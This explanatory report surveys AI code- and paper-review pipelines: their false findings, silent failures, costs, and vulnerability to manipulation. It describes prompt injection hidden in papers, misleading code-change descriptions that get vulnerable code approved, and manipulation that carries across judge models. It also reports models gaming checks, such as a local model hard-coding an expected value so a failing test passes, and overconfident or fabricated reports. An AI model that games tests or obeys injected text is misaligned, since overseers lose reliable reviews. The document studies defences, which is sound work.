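Curl, a widely used program for transferring data over the internet, shows how much the number of false findings depends on the definition. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) acknowledges that by October the company had more candidate vulnerabilities than people could review. Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which scans projects that sign up and sends them the results. On 5 November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email, 44 rated low and one medium.

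In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg, who leads the curl project, reports that its maintainers confirmed five of the 45 findings as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. They judged that three others weren't bugs and that one was completely wrong.

The share of reports that were false was 89% if only vulnerabilities count as real findings, and 9% if any genuine problem counts. A company could honestly publish either figure. Someone had to read nine reports for each vulnerability, or 1.1 for each genuine problem.

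The second one is close to the rates the security firms found. Many of curl's ordinary bugs might have passed under Anthropic's definition, which includes real bugs outside a project's threat model (the attacks it tries to defend against). So the gap between 94.2% and 11% may be mostly because the checkers asked different questions. Other differences probably matter too. People have searched curl for vulnerabilities for decades, so few serious ones may be left, and the project had recently raised its bar for low-severity vulnerabilities.

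Stenberg concluded that the reports were of high quality but far too often described ordinary bugs as vulnerabilities. Such bugs made up 80% of these reports, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl had received earlier in the year.

### What false findings do to the people who receive them

Pipelines produce findings easily, but someone has to read each one to find out whether it is false. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes how this affected curl. The early AI-written reports named functions that didn't exist and included invented debugger sessions. Maintainers burned out from replying "This isn't real" many times a day, and on 1 February 2026 the project stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports.

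Invented reports have since become rare. In October, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that AI-assisted reports are typically accurate but much too wordy. This has not reduced maintainers' work, because better reports take longer to assess. A maintainer can dismiss a report about a made-up function in minutes, but needs hours to days to decide whether a real bug is also a vulnerability. Even at two hours each, curl's 45 reports would take 90 hours to assess, or 18 hours for each confirmed vulnerability.

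Maintainers can't stop reading the reports, because some describe real vulnerabilities and ignoring those would leave users exposed. A company running a pipeline on its own code can raise the reporting threshold when its engineers complain. But an open-source project may receive reports, often about the same bug, from many people running similar tools whose settings it can't control.

A false finding can also do damage if someone believes it. The fix proposed in the completely wrong report to curl would have replaced correct code with a version that introduced the vulnerability the report described.

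Real findings cause some of the same trouble as false ones when they arrive too quickly. By 18 November, the curl maintainers had still not dealt with eleven of the bugs from the scan, and Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial. Anthropic reported in May that several maintainers were severely short of time and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly.

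## Reviews that wrongly come back clean

An empty report can mean that the material is sound, that the reviewer read it and missed the fault, or that the reviewer never read it. Validation can't distinguish these cases because it tests findings, and an empty report contains none.

In *Leaning Into Uncertainty on Code Reviews*, the blogger darklyenergized, chief technology officer at a financial technology startup, describes a pipeline in which a judge model checks the findings of small local models. In summer 2026, the blogger came across a bug in the pipeline that gave the same green result whether the judge had cleared everything or had never run.

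Reviewers that do run can also return clean reports on faulty code. The same blogger collected six changes from the startup's code, each with a known bug, and had models review each change three times. A local model with 35 billion parameters, which saw only the changed lines, found none of the bugs in 18 attempts. In one case, a local model reported no problems with a change that charged customers twice. A frontier model did little better when it saw only the changed lines, but found the bug in 5 of 18 attempts when it could read the whole repository.

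In the example of 1,000 functions, one pass leaves about 965 unflagged, and 5 of them are faulty. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a function is faulty from 1% to about 0.5%, but the chance is still 1% if the session never ran.

A reviewer model's stated confidence may be unreliable. In seven tests, darklyenergized let a reviewer label a finding as certain or as a suspicion, and it chose "certain" every time, even when it was inventing a defect. The program that runs the model therefore needs independent evidence that a review took place.

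### Sessions that fail without an error

Cloudflare describes several ways that a session in its two pipelines can fail while seeming to finish normally.

| What goes wrong | Why it can look like a clean review | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model provider sends a temporary error as ordinary text | The program logs a successful task with no findings | Classify the text of the response as well as checking for error codes |
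| The model reaches its output limit | The answer stops partway, perhaps before a finding | Check why the output ended, and retry |
| The session crashes as it starts | It returns nothing | Stop it after 60 seconds of silence and record an error |
| Software that the reviewer depends on crashes | The run finishes suspiciously fast and suggests no further tasks | Mark runs with no findings as "shallow" and requeue them |

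Other failures weaken a review but don't leave it empty. Cloudflare's vulnerability reviewers run code in a sandbox that can fail to start, without any warning, if its container is misconfigured. When a model is overloaded, the merge-request system sends its work to an older version of that model, and after 25 minutes the system aborts any reviewer still running. A report is easier to interpret if it lists which reviewers finished and which model each one used.

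Output limits are hard to set. darklyenergized found that 43–50% of a local model's recent turns were hitting an old output limit, including one that stopped just before it could confirm a real bug. Without the limit, some turns finished and produced real findings, while others looped until the whole case timed out. The two kinds looked the same while running, so no single limit would have separated them. The program should record any session that reaches the limit as unfinished.

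Silent failures do more damage when they affect several passes over the same code. In the 1,000-function example, if a tenth of sessions failed silently and independently, four passes would find about 9.1 of the 10 faults instead of 9.4, because another pass usually finds what the failed one missed. If an outage instead stopped all four passes on the same tenth of the code, they would find only about 8.4.

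Requeuing every empty run can cost nearly as much as a full second pass. In that example, about 965 of the 1,000 checks come back empty. Requeuing makes more sense in Cloudflare's vulnerability search, where each task covers a larger area and reviewers are designed to over-report. But the rule misses reviewers that file a few findings and stop early, as it would have missed the single sessions in *PROBE*.

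Tracking coverage helps with this. Cloudflare's grid of code areas and attack classes shows which combinations have had little attention, even if reviewers have found something nearby. When the company changes a prompt, it also checks whether reviewers cover more cells on a test repository. A covered cell shows only that a reviewer worked on that combination, and the reviewer may still have missed a bug.

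### Files that nobody read

A session can also run normally but skip much of its material. *The Fourth Rule of The Foundry* (Bryson, November 2026) describes a Claude Sonnet agent that investigates a codebase before other agents change it. The agent wrote tidy, confident reports that didn't mention the files it hadn't opened.

To measure the problem, Bryson built a practice repository of 191 files and planted 48 facts that a good investigator should report. The agent found 35 of them in the first run, 35 in the second and all 48 in the third. It invented nothing, and the third run showed that it could find everything, so it probably missed facts because it sometimes skimmed.

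To fix this, Bryson gave each file to a separate session of Claude Haiku, a cheaper model, and split files longer than about 1,000 lines into overlapping sections. The investigating agent checks the results against its list of files, sends a reader to cover anything missed, and lists any files still unread at the end of its report. The new version found all 48 facts in each of three runs, but the cost per run rose from about $0.47 to $2.31. Using Haiku for the investigating agent too was cheaper, but one of those runs lost its entire report.

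This is a small test by the system's own developer, and the task was to report facts, which is easier than recognising faults. Reading every file therefore wouldn't guarantee such high recall in a review. But the list of unread files is useful in any pipeline, and ordinary code can produce it from the record of which files each session opened, without relying on the agent's own account.

### Text that steers the reviewer

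Someone can also influence the result by placing an instruction in the material under review, which is called *prompt injection*. A language model receives both its own instructions and the material as text, so it may follow the inserted instruction.

*Publish to Perish* (2025) reports that in June 2025 people found hidden instructions to AI reviewers in several papers posted online. When its researchers tried such an instruction on GPT-4o with two papers, it had no clear effect. The model still listed weaknesses, and it had rated both papers 8 or above even without the instruction.

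This leniency also makes the larger tests harder to interpret. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance rates to 100%. But many of the models accepted more than 95% of papers without the instructions, so their rates could rise only slightly. Acceptance by such a model is weak evidence that a paper is good, even if nobody has tampered with the paper.

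Newer models differ widely in how much hidden instructions affect their ratings. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues tested 12 models on 898 conference papers in May 2026. Hidden instructions led some models to give many low-scoring papers acceptance-level ratings. GPT-5.4 raised its score for only 9.5% of the papers it had originally rated below 8 out of 10.

The largest test on real reviewers was run by the organisers of ICML, a machine-learning conference, who hid a harmless instruction in every paper submitted for the 2026 meeting to catch people who used language models after agreeing not to. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) reports that most frontier models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time in tests before the deadline. The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total. The tests show that hidden text in a paper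 routinely reaches the model and that the model often acts on it, but a model might be less likely to follow an instruction to change its verdict.

Publishers and conferences now treat hidden instructions from authors as misconduct. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted a study in November 2026 that contained instructions to AI reviewers. But a pipeline that detects hidden text shouldn't attribute it to the author by default. NeurIPS, another large conference, also hid instructions in its 2026 submissions. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes a human reviewer who initially rejected a paper because he blamed its authors for them.

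A model's price and age don't reliably predict whether it will resist instructions embedded in its material. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models as agents in October 2026 and found that these instructions succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. Among the cheaper models, the rate was 8.4% for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano but 41.9% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The rate for the larger GPT-5 was 26.3%.

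An attack in the material can make a model do its job worse even if the model doesn't obey the attacker's instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate on its assigned tasks fell from 75% to 53% when an attack was present. Those tasks weren't reviews, but a reviewer affected in the same way could easily miss a fault.

Agarwal and colleagues suspect that whether a model followed hidden instructions depended partly on how it read the PDF. Removing hidden text is an obvious defence, but it would not stop visible wording from influencing a reviewer. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) reworded papers' abstracts without changing the science, and ratings rose by 1.31 points out of 10 with Gemini 3 Flash and by 0.88 with GPT-5.4 Mini.

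Most of these studies measured overall ratings of papers. A reviewer with a narrow task, such as checking one proof, may be harder to sway with a flattering abstract, particularly if it never sees the abstract. This is a guess, because none of the studies tested it.

### Misleading descriptions of code changes

A proposed code change usually comes with its author's description, and a reviewer may rely on that description instead of checking the code. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, June 2026) tested this with 1,062 changes that brought back known vulnerabilities under misleading descriptions. Eight models could inspect the repository before approving or rejecting each change.

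Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most of the changes. The five weaker models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, rejected fewer than 35% when the description relied on certain claims they couldn't check. They did better when the description contradicted the code they were shown.

The test is harder than ordinary review because it kept only changes that Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4 nano had approved in an earlier round, which partly explains those two models' low scores. The prompt also didn't mention security. But the description of a change still affected GLM-5's decisions. When GLM-5 approved a change under the description that misled it most, it rejected the identical code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time, so it could evidently recognise many of these faults.

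*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models flag vulnerable files when the prompt firmly states that the code has no bugs. The statement cut GPT-4o-mini's rate from 97.2% to 3.6%, but Claude Opus 4.5's only from 95.7% to 88.8%. GPT-4o-mini's drop is a smaller loss than it looks, because without the statement the model had also flagged almost 97% of the repaired files. It flagged nearly every file without the statement and almost none with it, so it wasn't distinguishing vulnerable files from repaired ones in either case.

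They also tested a defence on 32 vulnerable changes that two popular review tools had approved when given misleading text. Hiding the description stopped the tools from approving 16 of them. Also hiding the commit message and code comments stopped them from approving another 12. The tools had approved the remaining four even without misleading text, so the defence prevented every approval that the misleading text had caused.

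### Whether to show the author's description

The author's description of a change often helps a reviewer. *LAURA* (2025), a system that writes review comments, includes the description because it explains the change's purpose, scope and reasons. Without it, a reviewer may mistake a repair for a fault. When darklyenergized gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model a change that fixed a bug, the model reported the fixed bug as two serious findings. It reported neither when it was also given the author's description. This was a single change, but a model that is given a few edited lines without the reason for them could easily make the same mistake.

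So the description can reduce false findings, but the author can also use it to get real ones dismissed. Cloudflare handles part of this problem by stripping tags that could make the author's text look like part of the pipeline's own instructions, but false claims about the code written in ordinary sentences still get through.

At Cloudflare, developers can also influence the result after their code is reviewed, because the system treats a finding as resolved if the developer replies "won't fix". That is reasonable among colleagues who are responsible for the code, but it would be risky for changes from strangers.

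Melo and colleagues recommend listing the claims in a description and testing each one against the code, the tests and the project's history. If the author says a deleted check was redundant, for example, the reviewer has to find the other check.

A pipeline could combine this with hiding the description from the reviewers. Only the validator would read the description, and it would use it to reject a finding only if the relevant claim proved true. The reviewers would produce more false findings for the validator to remove, and none of these studies tests the combination. It still seems better than showing the description to everyone, because the description could no longer stop a reviewer from raising a problem.

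### Whether one text can mislead every reviewer

Adding reviewers gives less protection if they all read the same misleading text. In Cloudflare's merge-request system, for example, up to seven reviewers and the coordinator would all read a false claim in the shared file.

The evidence on whether the same text misleads different models comes from older models that graded answers. In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2025), manipulations that worked on one open model also worked on another 50.5–62.6% of the time. Mixed groups of five to seven models did better than any other defence in the study, but manipulation still succeeded against them 10.2–26.8% of the time.

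Small groups helped less. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded 39.4% of the time against three models and 26.8% against five. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports rates of 27–44% for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus individually, and 50–68% for open models. A group of three was about as easy to mislead as one of the stronger models alone. Different models make somewhat different errors, which is probably why the larger groups did better, but their errors overlap here as elsewhere.

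If a pipeline keeps every reviewer's findings, misleading text can hide a fault only if it misleads every reviewer that would otherwise have caught the fault. But if a coordinator reads the same text and can discard findings, misleading the coordinator is enough.

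## What a pipeline costs, and how it compares with one strong model

A pipeline costs money in three places. The reviewers read the material, the orchestrator validates their findings, and people deal with the findings that survive. If there are *n* reviewer passes at a cost of *r* each, *F* findings that cost *v* each to validate, and *S* surviving findings that each take up *h* worth of someone's time, then

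cost = *nr* + *Fv* + *Sh*

Model providers charge one price for the tokens a model reads (input) and a higher price for the tokens it writes (output). So *r* and *v* each equal the number of input tokens times the input price, plus the number of output tokens times the output price.

### An example at September 2026 prices

Suppose the reviewers run on GPT-6 Luna and the orchestrator runs on Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for Luna. Anthropic charges 40 times as much for Opus 5.5, at $4 and $20. Both models came out on 22 September 2026.

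Twenty reviewers each read 50,000 tokens and write 2,000. Together they report 30 findings. The orchestrator reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to validate each finding.

| Step | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 reviewers | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | $0.12 |
| Validation of 30 findings | 600,000 | 30,000 | $3.00 |

Validation makes up 96% of the model bill. Checking one finding costs $0.10, as much as about 17 reviewer passes. If only five of the 30 findings are real, the pipeline spends $2.50 of its $3.12 checking false ones.

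An extra reviewer therefore adds much more to the bill than the $0.006 it costs to run. If it reports an average of 1.5 findings, like the others, validating them costs another $0.15. Making the reviewers free would cut the bill by 4%, while halving the number of findings would cut it by almost half.

The comparison also depends on how many findings a stronger reviewer would report. Twenty sessions of Opus 5.5 reading the same material would cost $4.80. If they reported 15 findings instead of Luna's 30, the total with validation would be $6.30, about twice the cost of the pipeline with Luna, even though Opus's tokens cost 40 times as much. If Luna reported 47 more findings than Opus, the cost of validating them would cancel the saving.

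### Longer sessions, caching and discounts

The example assumes that each reviewer reads its material once and answers. A reviewer with tools works in steps, and at each step the program resends its instructions and the whole conversation to the model. Mane (2026), a software engineer, writes in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents* that most of an agent's cost comes from this input. If each Luna reviewer took ten steps and read 50,000 tokens at each, input for the twenty reviewers would cost $1.00 instead of $0.10.

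Caching removes most of that increase. When a prompt begins with text the provider has recently processed, the provider can reuse that work and charge less. OpenAI charges $0.01 per million cached tokens for Luna, a tenth of the usual price, which would bring the $1.00 down to about $0.19.

The saving is larger on validation, because Anthropic charges $0.20 per million cached tokens for Opus 5.5, a twentieth of the usual price. If 15,000 of the 20,000 tokens in each check are the same instructions and project background, caching them would reduce the cost of the 30 checks from $3.00 to about $1.35, excluding any charge for storing the text. Caching requires the shared text to come first in the prompt.

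Discounts on the reviewers save little. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, shows a 40% discount on Luna for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. In the example, this saves five cents. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 and $10 per million tokens, and using it instead of Opus as the validator would save $1.50, provided that it checks the findings as well as Opus does.

### What people's time adds

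If validation keeps 90% of the real findings and rejects 95% of the false ones, as in the earlier worked example, about six of the 30 findings remain. If an engineer earns $100 an hour and spends 15 minutes on each, reviewing them costs $150, almost 50 times the model bill.

Without validation, the engineer would have to read all 30 findings, at a cost of $750. Spending $3.00 on validation saves about $600 of the engineer's time, but it also loses half a real bug on average. At these prices, validation pays for itself if it rejects more than one finding in 250.

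This is the best argument for using a strong model as the checker. A free checker would save $3.00, but letting through one more false finding would cost $25 of the engineer's time. Likewise, a cheap reviewer that finds as many bugs as an expensive one can easily cost more overall if it leaves a few more false findings after validation.

Human review can cost far more than in this example. Assessing curl's 45 reports at two hours each and $100 an hour would cost $9,000, or $1,800 for each confirmed vulnerability. Lee (2026), in *Generation Got Cheaper Again. Verification Didn’t*, recommends tracking the cost per accepted change, including the time people spend reviewing and correcting the result. Lee sells consulting and a platform for running agents, but the recommendation doesn't depend on buying either.

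None of this includes the cost of building and maintaining the pipeline, or the cost of a bug that it misses. The cost of a missed bug is usually impossible to know in advance, but it can be high enough to justify a more expensive review of code that handles payments or passwords. For a throwaway script, it can be so low that almost any review is a waste.

### Cloudflare's merge-request reviewer

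The best source of real costs is Cloudflare's merge-request reviewer, for which the company has published figures from 10 March to 9 April 2026. The average run cost $1.19, and Cloudflare also gives the cost for each risk tier. The last column is calculated from the number of runs in each tier.

| Tier | Average cost | Median cost | 99th percentile | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | $0.20 | $0.17 | $0.74 | 3% |
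| Lite | $0.67 | $0.61 | $1.95 | 12% |
| Full | $1.68 | $1.47 | $5.05 | 85% |

Cloudflare's runs for the month cost about $156,000. The system reviewed each merge request 2.7 times on average, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25. Each reported finding cost about $0.98 on average, but Cloudflare hasn't published how many findings were correct, so the cost per real bug is unknown.

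If every run had cost as much as a full review, the bill would have been 41% higher, a smaller increase than the gap between $0.20 and $1.68 might suggest. The tiers probably save less than that, because a full review of a ten-line change would cost less than a full review of a large one.

Cloudflare spent 52% of the money on Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, which it uses only for the coordinator. The coordinator also wrote about half of all output tokens. Its share of the cost is much lower than the 96% for validation in the example. Cloudflare's main reviewers run on mid-priced models, so they account for more of the total. The coordinator also reads all the findings together instead of opening a new session for each.

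The cheapest model, Kimi K2.5, read 11.7 billion tokens. It is counted as free in the accounts because it runs on Cloudflare's own platform. Leaving out its cost probably makes little difference to the total. At Luna's September price, those tokens would have cost about $1,300, or less than 1% of the bill, and at five times that price, about 4%.

Cloudflare reports that it read 85.7% of its input tokens from cache. It uses the same base prompts for every run, and repeat reviews of a merge request share much of their context. Judging by the company's token counts, the 85.7% leaves out tokens written to the cache for the first time, and including them lowers the share to about 72%. A team whose reviewers each start with a different prompt would read less from cache and pay considerably more for the same input.

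### Why Anthropic's Code Review costs more

At $15–25 per review, Anthropic's Code Review costs 13–21 times as much as the average run of Cloudflare's system. This is partly because Cloudflare's average includes thousands of tiny changes and repeat reviews. Anthropic's product costs 9–15 times as much as Cloudflare's full reviews alone.

Most of the remaining difference is probably due to the amount of work. Anthropic's agents examine a change in the context of the whole codebase and check every candidate finding, which takes 20 minutes on average. Most of Cloudflare's reviewers have to stop after five minutes, and the coordinator checks the source only when it is unsure. According to Anthropic, the cost of a review rises with the size of the change, the complexity of the codebase and the number of issues that need verification. The last factor is the *Fv* term in the formula.

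The two figures also measure different things. Anthropic's is the price customers pay, while Cloudflare's is an internal figure that excludes the cost of Kimi and of the engineers who built and run the system. A small company can't get reviews for $1.19 without doing some of that engineering work itself.

The cost of reviewing a change depends as much on how often the review runs as on the price of each run. Customers can have Anthropic's product review a change once, after every push, or only when someone asks. At Cloudflare's rate of 2.7 runs per merge request, reviewing every push would cost $40–68 per change. Customers can also set a monthly spending cap, after which the product skips the review and posts a comment to report this, so that no one mistakes a missing review for one that found no problems.

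Nobody has published a test of both systems on the same changes, so it is unclear how many more bugs the more expensive one finds. At $100 an hour, a $20 review costs as much as 12 minutes of an engineer's time. That is cheap if the review regularly catches bugs that a $1.68 review would miss and that would take hours to track down later.

### Cheap filters first

Changing the order of a pipeline's steps can also save money. *TitanCA* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Singapore Management University built with the government's technology agency. By March 2026, the system had analysed code from more than 127,000 repositories and found 203 vulnerabilities that developers confirmed and fixed.

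TitanCA first compares each changed function with a database of known vulnerable ones. If there is no match, a model trained for the purpose classifies the function as vulnerable or safe, and those classified as safe go no further. The others go to a mock trial, in which one agent argues that the code is vulnerable, another defends it, a third summarises the exchange and a fourth gives the verdict. When the system runs in an organisation, a further stage uses models retrained on false findings from that organisation's code.

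In the first design, the trained model and the trial ran side by side, which wasted money because the trial needs several model calls for every function. Running the trained model first, as a cheap filter, cut the cost per function "substantially", though Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure.

The general rule comes from database software, which has to decide in what order to apply the conditions of a search. Suppose two checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per item and let through shares *s*₁ and *s*₂ of the items. Running the first check and then the second costs *c*₁ + *s*₁*c*₂ per item, because the second only sees what the first lets through. The reverse order costs *c*₂ + *s*₂*c*₁. The first order is cheaper when

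*c*₁ / (1 − *s*₁) < *c*₂ / (1 − *s*₂)

The check with the lowest cost per rejected item should run first. If an item has to pass both checks, and neither check is affected by the other's result, the order changes the cost but not which items survive.

Adding a filter changes which items get through. TitanCA's filter wrongly flags 20% of safe functions and catches a little over 77% of vulnerable ones. In the example of 1,000 functions with 10 faulty ones, it would pass on about 206. If the filter costs $0.001 per function and the strong check costs $0.10, the total falls from $100 to about $22, but about 2.3 of the 10 faulty functions never reach the strong check. Zhang and colleagues accept such losses because they think false findings do more damage in practice than missed bugs.

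The IBM system that derives its rules from past fixes has a filter that uses ordinary code instead of a model. Wu and colleagues tested it on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for handling images, where it dismissed 21,584 of the 30,594 places where a rule might apply. GPT-5-mini cost about two cents for each place it checked, so the filter saved roughly $400 per run. However, the filter also dismissed two of the 21 vulnerabilities that people later found in that version.

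### Small and strong models on the same candidates

After the filter and the removal of duplicates, Wu and colleagues had 8,115 places in Pillow to check. GPT-5-mini checked all of them ten times, and six other models checked them once each. Every model had the same narrow tasks, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons of cost. The table leaves out a small model that ran on the researchers' own hardware. Prices are from August 2026, and the GPT-5-mini figures are averages over its ten runs.

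| Model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Tokens used, millions | Findings | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $0.20 / $1.20 | 479 | 125 | $71 |
| GPT-5-mini | $0.25 / $2 | 723 | 134 | $161 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $3 / $15 | 166 | 8 | $330 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $2 / $12 | 311 | 36 | $575 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 / $30 | 311 | 121 | $869 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 / $30 | 309 | 127 | $900 |

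GPT-5.5 costs 20 times as much as GPT-5-mini for input and 15 times as much for output, but its run was only 5.6 times as expensive. GPT-5-mini used more than twice as many tokens, so the saving was smaller than the list prices imply.

One run of GPT-5-mini reported 78% of the findings that GPT-5.5 did. The overlap between two runs of GPT-5-mini was 79%, so replacing the small model with the strong one changed the results about as much as running the small one again. Ten runs of GPT-5-mini together covered 97–99% of the findings from GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The ten runs flagged fewer than a tenth of the candidates, so chance can't explain this coverage.

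Ten runs cost about $1,610, far more than the single run of GPT-5.5. For $900, a team could buy five runs of GPT-5-mini. On average, five runs report about 208 different places in the code, compared with 127 for GPT-5.5. This agrees with the AISLE test, in which three cheap models found more bugs for $66 than one model found for $128.

Nobody confirmed these findings, which is the main weakness of the comparison. Sonnet 4.6 reported only eight, and it may have missed a lot or correctly dismissed most of what the others flagged. Agreement between the small and strong models doesn't prove that a finding is real, since models often make the same mistakes. The 21 vulnerabilities that people later found in Pillow give only a little evidence. Five were among the candidates. A typical run of GPT-5-mini caught one of those five, and the ten runs together caught four.

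Validation could also use up the saving. Five runs of GPT-5-mini cost $95 less than one run of GPT-5.5 but produce about 81 more findings. If validating a finding costs more than about $1.20, the five runs cost more overall. They might still be worth it if enough of the extra findings are real.

Validation was the bottleneck when Wu and colleagues ran the system on 14 other programs, so cheaper reviewers would only have lengthened the queue of findings waiting for a test. Of the 2,933 findings, 1,099 had been rejected on the basis of tests and 808 were still waiting for one, 704 of them in FreeBSD.

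The same study compares whole systems on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that the developers later fixed.

| System | Model | Vulnerabilities found, of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's system | GPT-5-mini | 33 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scan | GPT-5.5 | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 |
| Visa's harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3 |

A small model told precisely where to look found more than stronger models that had to decide where to look themselves. But IBM's researchers built the winning system and tested it on only one project, without matching the budgets. A finding counted if it named the right function, even if it gave the wrong cause. The IBM system reported 103 findings with one model and 70 with another, while neither harness running Opus 4.8 reported more than 26. A larger share of the findings from Anthropic's harness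 seems to have matched a known vulnerability, so its users would have had fewer doubtful reports to check. The three other systems found eight vulnerabilities that the IBM system missed with both models.

### One model or several agents on scientific papers

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (November 2026) compares a multi-agent reviewer called Skepthical with single models. The researchers, who also built Skepthical, planted 357 errors, graded from subtle to blatant, in 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers. Skepthical uses models from three companies and has separate modules for mathematics, numbers, citations and general problems.

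The single models reviewed each paper in one call, with a one-sentence prompt, a 471-word checklist or almost 6,000 words of instructions taken from Skepthical. Claude Code, which could also run code and download papers, received the same long instructions. The researchers measured false findings by running every reviewer on the original papers and having a panel of models and automatic checks assess what it flagged.

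| Reviewer | Errors caught, astrophysics | Errors caught, machine learning | False findings, astrophysics | False findings, machine learning | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 77% | 2.8% | 4.0% | $2.41 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7, long instructions | 61% | 73% | 3.5% | 6.8% | $1.73 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61% | 81% | 3.4% | 13.0% | about $0.55 |
| GPT-5.5, checklist | 69% | 76% | 17.1% | 21.4% | not reported |
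| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60% | 64% | 8.7% | 9.2% | about $0.45 |

The costs come from the astrophysics papers. The single-model figures are averages across three companies' models, so GPT-5.5 may have cost somewhat more or less.

On astrophysics, Skepthical caught 9 percentage points more of the errors than GPT-5.5 with the long instructions, at a cost of about $5 for each additional error. On machine learning, it caught slightly fewer, though the difference could be due to chance. With only a checklist, GPT-5.5 caught about as many errors as Skepthical in both fields but made many more false findings, so Skepthical's extra agents may improve precision more than recall.

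That advantage is uncertain, because Skepthical's own mathematics module judged which mathematics findings were false. Half of all the false findings were about mathematics, and the module may well accept findings that it would have produced itself. The panel models' verdicts on general problems also agreed only moderately, and nobody compared the panel's verdicts on false findings with a person's.

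The agents helped largely by doing work that a single call couldn't do. Skepthical has to download and read cited papers, and it caught 47% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other reviewer caught more than 29%. Claude Code could have downloaded the papers too, but it never did. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, where the models seem to have learned enough of the literature to notice many citation errors without downloading the papers.

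Skepthical's specialist module for numbers identified 27 of the 36 numerical errors that the system found in astrophysics papers, but its module for mathematics identified only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors. The general review, in which models read the whole paper, found most of the mathematical errors. Anyone paying for a specialist module should check whether the general review would find the same errors without it.

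Spending more on an agent helped only when it had detailed instructions. With a one-sentence prompt, Claude Code caught 29% of the astrophysics errors, compared with 37% for the same model in a single call. The long instructions raised Claude Code's catch rate to 61% and its cost per paper about fivefold. Two small models trained on peer reviews or error detection ran on the researchers' own hardware with no API fee, but caught less than 3% of the errors in either field.

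These comparisons don't hold cost equal. For the price of one Skepthical review, someone could run a single model about four times with the long instructions and combine the results. The researchers didn't test this, though it is the obvious alternative given how much repeated passes help elsewhere.

### The case for one strong model

A single session with a strong model costs much less than the pipeline when the material is small. In the example at the start, twenty reviewers read 50,000 tokens each. If they all read the same 50,000 tokens to look for different kinds of bug, Opus 5.5 could read them once and write 10,000 tokens for $0.40, compared with $3.12 for the pipeline. Even seven such reviews would cost less than the pipeline. The single session would also process the whole change at once, produce fewer duplicates and need less code that can fail silently.

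The pipeline also loses its cost advantage if the strong model has to read too much to check the findings, a problem Mane calls the "verification tax". If it needed all 50,000 tokens to validate each of the 30 findings, validation would cost $6.60, more than the $4.80 for having Opus do all the reviewing itself. As a rough rule, cheap reviewers save money only if the number of findings times the tokens needed to check each one is well below the size of the material.

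Mane divides an agent's work into labour, where someone can write down in advance how to check the result, and judgment, where nobody can. Cheap models should do the labour and strong models the judgment. By this definition, deciding whether code is correct is judgment, and Mane gives reviewing to the strong model. But a cheap model can read a large codebase and reduce it to a short list, as long as it doesn't check its own work. In one of Mane's experiments, the correct result was a failing test, but in 10 of 13 configurations a local model made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code.

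Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, also suggests keeping the main task in one session and delegating side tasks that don't need the project's full context, such as finding out how an existing service handles logins. Writing a feature is hard to divide, because each part depends on decisions made in the others.

Reviewing is one of the exceptions, since reviewers can look for bugs in different files without waiting for each other. A large repository also may not fit in a single session, and even when it does, the session may stop after a few findings, as GPT-5.6 Luna did in *PROBE*. These are reasons to use many sessions, but not necessarily cheap models. Cloudflare's vulnerability search, for example, splits the work into narrow tasks but still uses the best model available.

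Zhang and colleagues' work also supports splitting the task. They first trained a single model to do the whole job, and it found a reasonable share of the vulnerabilities but produced too many false findings to manage. This is only weak evidence against using one of today's strongest models alone, since they are much more capable than a model trained for one task. However, the paper-reviewing system that gave each section its own agent caught fewer errors than a single prompt did, which is evidence against splitting.

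For a change of a few hundred lines, it makes sense to start with one session of a strong model and add reviewers only if they find real bugs that it misses. Cheap reviewers are more likely to save money on a whole codebase, especially if ordinary code can narrow down where they look and a short test can show whether each finding is real. Lee suggests comparing models on five to ten representative tasks and recording review time, rework and cost, including the cost of failed runs. The same method would work for comparing a pipeline with a single model, as long as both get the same total budget.
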